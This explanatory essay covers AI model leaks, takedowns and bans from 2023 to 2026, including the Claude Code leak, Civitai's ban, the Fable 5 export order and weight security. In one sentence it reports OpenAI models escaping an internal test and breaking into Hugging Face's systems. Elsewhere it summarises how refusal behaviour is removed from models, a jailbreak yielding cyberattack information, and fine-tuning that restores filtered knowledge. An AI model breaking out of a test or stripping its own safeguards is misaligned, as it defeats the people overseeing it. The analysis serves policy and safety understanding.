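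Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was "in the worst place of all", fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it. This was a reasonable description of the first week, though running the model was harder than finding it. Running it took a powerful machine and some skill until llama.cpp and similar projects removed most of the difficulty.

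### Did Meta's takedowns matter?

On March 20 Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice against AI researcher Shawn Presser's repository llama-dl, which contained a script for downloading the LLaMA weights. GitHub disabled llama-dl and all its forks, 403 repositories in total. Uploads of the weights also came down from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, but at least one version that many tutorials relied on stayed there for months.

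By the time of the notice, the torrent had been public for 17 days, and llama.cpp and Alpaca were already out. The 403 repositories held directions to the weights. They could hardly have held the weights themselves, because GitHub rejects ordinary files over 100 MB. Nobody published download counts from before and after the notice, but the notice can't have made much difference to anyone able to use a torrent. It may have put off some people who wanted a single command that did everything.

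There is also little sign that the notice backfired. Some programmers complained loudly, but the people likely to run a language model at home had been hearing about LLaMA for weeks. In the earlier model, m was close to 1 because few people were left to tell, and f was only slightly below 1.

Meta's license had a clearer effect than its notices. The Alpaca team published its code and training examples but held back its weights. The Vicuna team at first published only the difference between its weights and LLaMA's:

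published file = Vicuna − LLaMA

The published Vicuna file contained only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so people needed a copy of LLaMA to use it. Companies were even more careful. The software company Databricks built its chatbot Dolly 2.0 on a different model so that businesses could use it legally. As with PGP and DeCSS, the rules held back organizations with lawyers far more than individuals.

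On July 18, 2023, Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Few people had a reason to use the leaked model after that. Meta might well have published Llama 2 even without the leak. It had been publishing AI research for years, and *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company said within days of the leak that it would not stop.

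### NovelAI and Miqu

NovelAI, a small American company, sold subscriptions to a service that generated stories and, from October 3, 2022, anime-style images. On October 6, an intruder broke into the company's GitHub account and copied its source code and models, which were available by torrent by the next day. NovelAI confirmed the breach and kept the service running.

Its picture model was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, which another company, Stability AI, had published that August. People who already ran Stable Diffusion at home could therefore use NovelAI's model with hardly any extra work, and within days the most popular free program for doing so supported it. Hobbyists then began merging it with other models. In the simplest kind of merge, a program takes two models with the same structure and averages each pair of corresponding weights:

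new weight = ½ × (weight in model A) + ½ × (weight in model B)

The result is a working model that draws somewhat like both. Other people merged these merged models again, and hobbyists widely believed that many of the anime models they shared over the next year contained some of NovelAI's weights. Takedown notices could not cleanly remove those weights. A host can delete a file that is identical to the leaked one, but the averaged file has different numbers throughout, and proving where they came from takes some investigation. NovelAI dealt with the problem mostly by releasing better models in late 2023.

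On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only as a hosted service. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had trained that model starting from Llama 2, which Meta had released openly.

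Mensch left a comment on the file's Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, but he did not publicly demand that anyone take it down. The file stayed up, and hobbyists fine-tuned it and merged it with other models, although they had only a quantized copy and couldn't recover the lost precision. Nobody had a license to use it, which kept most businesses away. By April Meta had published Llama 3, which was at least as good for most purposes.

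The three companies reacted very differently, but in each case a determined person could still get the model. Three cases are too few to show that the response never matters, particularly as demand for the models differed. But the leaked models lost most of their appeal only when something better came out, which took less than three months for Miqu, under five for LLaMA and about a year for NovelAI.

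### Claude Code

Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. This local program, known as a harness, selects the text sent to the model and runs the commands the model generates. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a site for sharing software packages, in a compact form that people can hardly read.

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic published release 2.1.88 of its AI coding tool with a 59.8 MB source map, a debugging file that links the compact program to the code its programmers wrote. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that the file contained all of that code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic's packaging software makes source maps by default, and nobody had set it to leave them out. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, was among the first to notice. Anthropic withdrew the release, but copies spread on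 GitHub within hours. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company blamed human error and said the release had exposed no customer data or credentials.

The harness can't write code without a model, so people who copied it still had to pay Anthropic for access to Claude or connect it to another model. Anthropic therefore kept all the control that comes with a hosted service.

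The leak exposed some of Anthropic's secrets. The code described unreleased features, such as an assistant that keeps working in the background and a "dream" system that tidies up its memory between jobs. Another feature inserts fake tools into the data Claude Code sends, to make that data less useful to competitors for training their own models. Outside developers had already worked out much of how the program operated, and according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the new information was the company's plans. Takedown notices do little about that kind of loss, because competitors can use the plans after reading them once.

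### How one notice disabled 8,100 repositories

Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Developers soon complained that they had lost forks of Claude Code's official public repository, where Anthropic posts examples and documentation. A developer known as Theo said his fork contained none of the leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

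GitHub's rules explain how this could happen. Since 2014 it has not disabled forks along with the original unless the notice explicitly includes them, according to GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). But if there are more than 100 repositories in the network, the sender can include them all by stating that, judging from a sample, all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original. GitHub then disables the whole network without anyone having looked at each fork. Meta and Anthropic had both used this wording before:

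| Notice | Repositories listed | Repositories GitHub disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2023: LLaMA download script | 1 | 403 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: earlier Claude Code leak | About 190 | 438 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: modified copy of Claude Code | 12 | 15 |
| Anthropic, 2026: Claude Code leak | 97, after correction | About 8,100, then 97 |

An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its code, in a smaller accident. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) filed a notice against a copy of that code and the copy's forks. A companion notice (Anthropic, 2025) covered a version whose maker had removed the login requirement. Those networks contained a few hundred repositories at most. In 2026, the copy Anthropic named was apparently connected to the network of Anthropic's own public repository, so a claim about "most of the forks" covered thousands of people who had copied code Anthropic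 had meant to share.

The repository owners also got no chance to object first. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* gives owners about one business day to change a repository if that would fix the problem. GitHub skips this step when the sender of a takedown notice claims that the entire repository infringes, as Anthropic did.

Within hours, Anthropic cut its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) on the legal blog IPKat. Those 97 repositories were about 1.2% of the original number. Boris Cherny, the engineer in charge of Claude Code, said the company had not meant to take down the other forks and was working with GitHub to restore them.

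Many reports got the takedown numbers wrong. Jenkins's title gives 8,100 notices, and Heise's *Claude Code Leak* repeated the figure as 8,100 requests. That would be about three times GitHub's total for all of 2025, which Jenkins gives as 2,661 notices affecting 47,288 repositories. GitHub's own record, quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, describes a single network of 8.1 thousand repositories. The Wall Street Journal called these repositories "copies and adaptations" of the leaked code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, but most apparently weren't, since Anthropic withdrew its claim against nearly all of them.

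No one knows how many real copies there were. The count of 97 excludes copies that people uploaded separately instead of forking, and the code was still spreading on GitHub while the notices went out. By April 1 the original files had become harder to find, according to PiunikaWeb, so the notice had some effect on casual visitors. A notice that was accurate from the start would probably have had much the same effect without giving thousands of developers a reason to complain.

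### Rewriting the leaked program

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, expected Anthropic to take action against copies of the code. In the first hours after the leak, he used Codex, a rival coding assistant from OpenAI, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python. He put the result on GitHub as Claw-Code. Others later helped convert most of it to Rust.

A rewrite can survive a takedown because copyright protects the way a program is written, not the ideas behind it. Companies that want to imitate a program safely use a "clean room", in which one group of engineers studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. That used to take months. Jin had a working version of Claw-Code by morning, but he and his software had access to the leaked code, so there was no clean room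 in the usual sense. A court might decide that Claw-Code is a translation, which would need Anthropic's permission just as a translated novel needs its author's.

Anthropic's own claim also has a weakness, because Claude reportedly wrote around 90% of Claude Code, and American law doesn't give copyright to work that a machine creates by itself. Jenkins thinks the outcome depends partly on whether Anthropic's programmers used Claude as a tool or let it make the creative decisions. No court has ruled on either issue. Claw-Code was still on GitHub when Jenkins wrote at the end of April.

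Fear of a ban led directly to the rewrite of Claude Code, which, much like the scanned PGP books, produced a copy with a better legal excuse. It is less clear that the takedowns made Claw-Code popular. An anonymous page, ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026), records about 39,900 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, on March 31 itself. If that is right, much of the interest came before most people had read about the takedowns. Some of those early stars may have been for the leaked code. According to Claw-Code's disclaimer, the repository is "now centred on" Python rather than the leaked files, which suggests that it once contained them.

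Star History's *ultraworkers/claw-code* (2026) counted 191,900 stars for Claw-Code on May 19, more than almost any other project on GitHub. By June 11 the total had risen by less than 1%. A huge burst of attention was followed by very little, much as with the HD DVD key. Stars show reach, but nobody has published figures for how many people use Claw-Code to write programs. The available evidence suggests the number is small. According to ghtrends, its makers describe it as closer to an exhibit than a product and send people with real work to do to two related projects, which had 889 and 511 stars.

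Programmers already had good open coding assistants, including Codex, whose code OpenAI publishes. Another, OpenCode, had been available since 2025, although PiunikaWeb presented it as an overnight rewrite of the leaked program. Because these alternatives existed, the leak probably did more to inform competitors than to change which tools programmers used.

Model weights contain no readable instructions, so nobody can rewrite them as they could a program's code. The closest equivalent is to train a new model. Meta had described LLaMA's training data in a paper, and in April 2023 a group led by the company Together started publishing a similar collection. Students at Berkeley used it to train a substitute called OpenLLaMA. Training is much slower than rewriting a program. Meta reported that the smallest LLaMA took the equivalent of about 82,000 hours on a single high-end chip and the largest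 about a million, though thousands of chips can share the work.

Developers can cheaply imitate a model by training another on its answers, a method called distillation. A Stanford team trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples obtained from one of OpenAI's hosted models for less than $500, without access to that model's weights. The imitation was far from complete, but it showed that a model's ideas and behavior can leak even when its weights are secure.

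### Malware posing as the leaked code

Criminals were offering fake copies of the leaked code by April 1. They advertised the source code with "unlocked enterprise features" in GitHub repositories, some of which appeared near the top of Google's results. Anyone who ran the download installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

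The takedowns may have helped the criminals slightly, since people look in less familiar places when the well-known copy disappears. But the takedowns can't have been the main cause, because Trend Micro found that what was probably the same group had been spreading the same malware since February under the names of more than 25 other products, few of which had been banned. The group only needed a name that people were searching for. The problem was also smaller than some headlines suggested. Trend Micro confirmed malware in two of the 104 repositories with related names that appeared in the week after the leak.

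### Have the weights of a leading closed model leaked?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a developer losing the weights of a leading model it meant to keep private. Nolan reported that the Claude Code leak did not expose Claude's weights. NovelAI's leaked model was a modified version of a public one, and Mistral's was an old model that a customer already had on its own computers. A copy of Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, appeared online in July 2024, but Meta published the model the next day.

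In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an attack that turned out to come from OpenAI models that had got out of an internal test. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered it under the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". In the Hugging Face attack, "escape" meant that the models had broken into another company's systems, and nobody posted their weights for others to download.

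The lack of any public copy is good evidence that ordinary people can't run these models at home, but much weaker evidence that no one has stolen them. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu wanted others to have the weights, and the leaks were publicly visible within days. A government or competitor that stole weights would have strong reasons to keep them secret, and the company might never find out.

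## Removing or banning published AI models, 2025–2026

Developers chose to publish the weights of most AI models that people run at home. Other people altered these models and shared their versions on a few large hosting sites. A site can delete a model and a government can forbid companies to use it, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded. In 2025 and 2026, hosting sites deleted tens of thousands of models, and officials in the United States and China considered restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download.

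### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a website for sharing image-generation models. Many of its files were small add-ons that made a general model, such as Stable Diffusion, draw a particular person. People used them to make sexual images of women without their consent. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The article predicted that the ban would seriously hamper people making these sexual images, at least for a while.

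Earlier that month, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had reported nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. After the ban, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich listed at least 50,000 such models that Civitai had deleted. A reporter checked their list against Hugging Face and found that volunteers had reuploaded more than 5,000 of the models there (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

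| | Models of real people |
|---|---|
| On Civitai and Hugging Face before the ban | Nearly 35,000 |
| Deleted by Civitai after the ban | At least 50,000 |
| Found again on Hugging Face later in 2025 | Over 5,000 |

More models were deleted than had been counted beforehand, probably because Hawkins and colleagues looked at only two families of image models. Volunteers had re-uploaded about a tenth of the deleted models that the Zurich researchers knew of. The true share could be higher, since the reporter could find only the copies that the volunteers had indexed. The volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the re-uploaded models would account for much more than a tenth of the earlier downloads.

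Civitai had given the volunteers time to copy the files. Users started organizing on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when the site indicated that its rules would change. Civitai then announced the ban and allowed uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Deleting everything without notice would have left the volunteers fewer files to copy, but it would have been harder on people with harmless files.

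The volunteers gave the copies generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not turn them up. People had to know about a separate index to find them. This probably kept some casual users away, but not anyone who made an effort. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in December 2025 that the material was not difficult to find.

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but the company was slow to enforce them. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), some models that broke the rules stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, and others were still up after the company eventually removed some.

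Nobody has published download figures from after the ban, so its effect on use is uncertain. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 282,154 comments from a 4chan thread where people make and trade these images. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, possibly because people were looking for replacements. The researchers think Civitai's policy shows that hosting sites can act effectively. But their data begin on June 9, after Civitai announced the ban, so they can't compare the thread before and after the announcement.

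Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied another part of 4chan for 41 days in early 2026. Of the models people shared there, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. This figure doesn't show what share of deleted models survive, because the study could include only models that had survived. If a site deleted 1,000 models and 900 vanished completely, forum users would go on sharing the other 100, and each would count as a deleted model that was still available.

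People shared 98.7% of the models through a single archive. Losing it would remove most of the forum's supply at once, at least until someone rebuilt it, so the supply is much less secure than if the same files were spread across many independent hosts.

Deleting models of celebrities also does little to help most of the people in these images. In Cui and colleagues' sample, 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, while the shared models overwhelmingly imitated female celebrities. General tools can alter or animate an existing photograph without a model of the person in it. Civitai's ban may well have made it less convenient to use models of specific people just as users were moving to these general tools.

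### Models without their safety training

People can undo a language model's safety training without fine-tuning it. In 2024 Andy Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part made models much more willing to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Other people now do this routinely and publish the altered models.

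Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of their safeguards. This count of listings probably includes many versions of the same few popular models, and it doesn't show how many people used them.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. A model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for any of those things, and the developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into an "answering machine". In early October Hugging Face took down a model whose maker had openly marketed it for cyberattacks. Other models with similar descriptions, including some by the same maker, were still on the site in November. The company didn't respond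 when asked why it had removed only that one.

If Hugging Face judges models by how their makers advertise them, a maker can evade the rule by rewriting the description. A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to evade, but someone would have to test thousands of models, and many of them would also be useful to people defending computer systems.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed is different. He is probably right that taking these models off Hugging Face would mostly affect less skilled users, who may matter more as the models improve. In September, Anthropic found that one Chinese open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, after its safety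 restrictions were removed, the model complied with every harmful request.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, 2026. Fewer customers had access to a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled and never published their weights. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to produce information on how to carry out a cyberattack, which prompted the government to act.

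At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. In the 1990s, Netscape had handled a similar problem by asking people to confirm that they were in North America before they downloaded the stronger version of its browser. A location check would not have been enough here, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

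Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. The company had looked at a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all releases of new models. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its product, and outsiders couldn't see the government's evidence.

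| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The government issued the order, and Anthropic withdrew both models |
| June 26 | The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifted the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 came back with extra safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. Some users complained that it also refused basic biology questions and ordinary coding work.

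The order was the first U.S. export control on a leading AI model itself rather than on the chips that run it, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). It stopped use almost at once because customers had no copies to keep. The State Department's rules never stopped the use of PGP, which was on computers all over the world before anyone tried to enforce them. But the AI order, though meant for foreigners, also cut off every American customer for more than two weeks.

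The controls on the two models have ended, but the government still influences which models companies release. OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each early customer for GPT-5.6 before the model's wider release in July. The administration has since drawn up a framework for AI models. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

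### Did the order send people to open models?

The news agency AFP reported in July that the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI had increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. The story, published by Hürriyet Daily News as *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, quoted a music company's founder who said that losing Fable had made him see open models as an alternative. This is plausible because a business can lose access to a hosted model overnight but can keep running weights it has downloaded.

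The story's main figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 55% of its usage in January and 33% in June. But the order came on June 12, when about 90% of those six months had passed. If their share fell at a steady rate, about 20 of the 22 points of decline came before the order.

Two figures are too few to show whether the decline was steady or came suddenly in late June. Even if it was sudden, the order would be only one possible cause. AFP noted that hosted models were getting more expensive and that, around the same time, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, a free model that came close to the best American ones on several tests. Anthropic's customers had also had Fable 5 for only three days, so its withdrawal can't have removed much established usage.

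Weekly figures would give a much better test. If the order mattered, the three companies' share should have dropped faster after June 12 than before, and might have recovered a little after July 1. OpenRouter would still be a poor source for a general trend, because people choose it partly to switch easily between models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

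The order may have persuaded some businesses to keep an open model in reserve. That could matter a good deal in the long run even if it doesn't show up in June's usage. But so far, the only evidence that the order caused a surge is a few interviews and a decline that mostly happened before the order.

### The argument over open-weight models

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. American officials soon began discussing several kinds of measures in response.

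The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). American companies would then have needed a license to use their models. On July 22 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese firms that carried out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks", quoted in Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). A White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Some officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models altogether.

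Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models, organized an open letter against restrictions. It came out on July 24 and had 77 signatories within three days, according to the trade site PPC Land. A later version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 250. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined within days, leaving Anthropic the only leading American AI company that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

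The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them is risky. Many signatories sell chips, computing or software that people use with open models, so they also had money at stake.

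Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban. He wrote that released weights can't be withdrawn and that open models may be riskier for that reason. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The DVD cases support his argument, since courts stopped companies from selling copying software, and people who wanted to copy discs used free programs.

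He backed three other measures: tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where someone might make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. Nobody has settled this disagreement, and the answer could easily be different for software, which companies can sometimes fix within days.

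Mike Masnick, who coined the term "Streisand effect", thought Amodei's distinction meant little. His Techdirt article, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), said in its headline that the company just wanted to ban everything that made the models good. He argued that restrictions would lead developers to build on foreign tools, much as the internet came to run on Linux. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

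Masnick has a point that a compulsory test can amount to a ban on an open model, because the developer can't publish the weights if the model fails. A company with a hosted model could add safeguards and try again, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but users can remove most safeguards from an open model. The tests could therefore apply the same rules to all models and still stop many more open models than closed ones. Amodei would presumably accept that result if the tests showed the blocked models were dangerous. He also acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

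Masnick was also skeptical of the distillation charge. The first claims were that Moonshot had copied Fable 5, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about three days in June and two weeks in July before K3 appeared. That left very little time to collect the model's answers and train on them, though Moonshot could still have distilled Anthropic's earlier models.

Writers at two Washington research groups also opposed a ban on Chinese models. An Atlantic Council article advised regulating conduct rather than code. A Brookings article compared a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars and blamed those tariffs for higher prices.

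### Could a ban work?

According to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, by late July it seemed certain that the administration would put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. But a general ban on open-weight models was still hypothetical on November 4, when Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what such a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

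The effect of a ban would depend on whom it bound. Most American companies would probably obey a ban on using Chinese models, because their lawyers and customers would ask which models they use. Ordering Hugging Face to remove the models would also have a large effect, because so many people get them there. Neither measure would stop people who already had the files from sharing them, or hosts in uncooperative countries from distributing them.

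The effect of a ban also depends on a model's size. People can secretly run a small model on a laptop, but the largest open models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive hardware. Most people use them through companies that rent out computing, which a government can order to comply. A ban could therefore cut American use of the most capable open models quite sharply, even with copies all over the internet. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

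American courts might object to bans on AI models on free speech grounds. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections in case they do. Judges protected encryption source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read billions of numbers that way, so weights look more like the gun files in the New Jersey case, where the free speech claim failed. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and no court has decided whether weights are speech.

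### Possible export restrictions in China

In July, Beijing was apparently considering its own limits on exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models, according to Uren.

Such limits would have little effect on the copies of Kimi K3 that people abroad already have. They could affect its successors if companies needed a license before publishing, while they still had the only copies. The effect would then depend largely on how often officials refused licenses.

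This would be a change for Chinese companies that have used open releases to win customers from American ones. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had predicted in the AFP story that China would not want models as powerful as Mythos to be open either.

### Copying models in advance

Civitai's users had a few weeks to save the models they wanted. A website called Pirate Face aims to copy open models before anyone bans them. It offers permissively licensed models from Hugging Face as torrents. In September 2026 the site listed more than 669,000 eligible models and advertised torrents that could "never be taken down", according to its *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*.

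"Eligible" means only that Pirate Face could offer the model. A torrent doesn't contain the model's files, so without seeders (computers that share the files) there is nothing to download. For now, Pirate Face also lets people download from Hugging Face, but that won't work once the model is gone from there, which is when a mirror matters most.

The site's front page showed nine trending models. Three had one seeder, one had three, three had seven, one had nine, and the last had none listed. One of the models with a single seeder took up 765 GB, more than many people's hard drives can hold. The page also had pictures of models with 1,240 or 1,800 seeders, but these were illustrations of how the service might look.

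A small calculation shows how much those numbers matter. Suppose each seeder has a 30% chance of still sharing the file a year later, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is left is

1 − 0.7^n,

where n is the number of seeders today. With one seeder that is 30%, with seven it is about 92%, and with nine it is 96%. The 30% is invented, and the seeders may not be independent. If one enthusiast runs several of them, or Pirate Face does, they could all disappear together. The Stanford system for preserving library files keeps at least six copies of an item, each under a separate administrator who has agreed to look after it. Five of Pirate Face's nine trending models fell short of six, and nobody sharing the others had necessarily agreed to anything.

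These were also among the most popular models on the site. Most of the other 669,000 probably have fewer seeders, and many may have none.

The number of seeders today understates how many people could bring a popular model back if Hugging Face deleted it. People have little reason to share a file that Hugging Face gives away quickly and for free, so more of them might start if a ban seemed likely. Anyone with an old copy could also start sharing it after the deletion. Pirate Face lists a checksum for each file, a short code computed from its contents, which strangers could use to confirm that nobody had tampered with the copy.

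But they would need to have kept the files. One of the trending models with seven seeders had 7.3 million downloads, so many people must have a copy, and it would almost certainly survive without Pirate Face. Obscure models that a few dozen people once tried are the ones that need a mirror, but volunteers are least likely to keep sharing them. A court could also order internet providers to block the index site, as courts have done with The Pirate Bay, and people would then have to find the torrents elsewhere.

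## What the record implies for containing AI models

Containing an AI model means keeping its weights, or the dangerous things it can do, from spreading. Once a popular model is on thousands of hard drives, nobody can take the files back. A developer that still holds every copy has a much better chance of containing the model. A government may also be able to limit what people do with their copies by controlling the hardware they need to run them.

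### Securing the weights

The weights of a closed model are stored on machines that its developer owns or rents. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a report on how to protect them from theft. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded governments, could carry out each one. As RAND points out, a thief who takes the weights gets the product of everything the company spent on data, research and computing.

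The report defines five security levels. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL3 can stop organized cybercriminals and dishonest employees, and one at SL5 can stop a government that has made the company a priority target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that companies don't publish their levels. The speaker estimated that most leading companies had nearly finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If this one person's estimate is close, a determined government could probably still steal a leading model. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes work on turning SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt, and adds that the companies' security teams want more protection but are trying not to slow development.

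The leaks that became public required far fewer resources than a government has. LLaMA and Miqu apparently leaked through people who had legitimate copies, and an intruder broke into NovelAI through a GitHub account. Giving fewer people a copy may help prevent leaks like the first two as much as better defenses would.

The size of the file also gives a little protection at this stage. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, downloading the 765 GB model on Pirate Face takes

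765 × 8 ÷ 1 = 6,120 seconds,

or about 1.7 hours, so size hardly slows anyone down once a model is public. But a developer controls the connections out of its own data centers. If it capped outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights at one megabyte per second, the same copy would take almost nine days, and its security staff would have much longer to notice. A thief could shorten that by compressing the weights first.

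### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Good security doesn't help a developer that plans to publish a model's weights. Safety training doesn't help much either, since people can undo it for a few hundred dollars. The developer can instead try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. Their filter first checked each training document against a list of terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 papers on risky biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, then screened the rest and removed those that looked dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the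 researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the term list.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They compared the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on this test, and random guessing 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

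The more important test was whether someone could put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed, and the models resisted for 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and one of them quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

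That is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the attack would cost around $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They think the text would be harder to get than the computing, because the questions and papers they used cost their makers over $200,000 to assemble. They haven't tested how good the text would need to be.

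A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone pastes into the conversation or that it finds with a search tool. Another safeguard, added after training, blocked this, but none of the defenses the researchers tried worked against fine-tuning and pasted text combined. They point out that a person with such a search tool could read the results directly, so the model might not add much. Their models were also small and much weaker than the leading ones.

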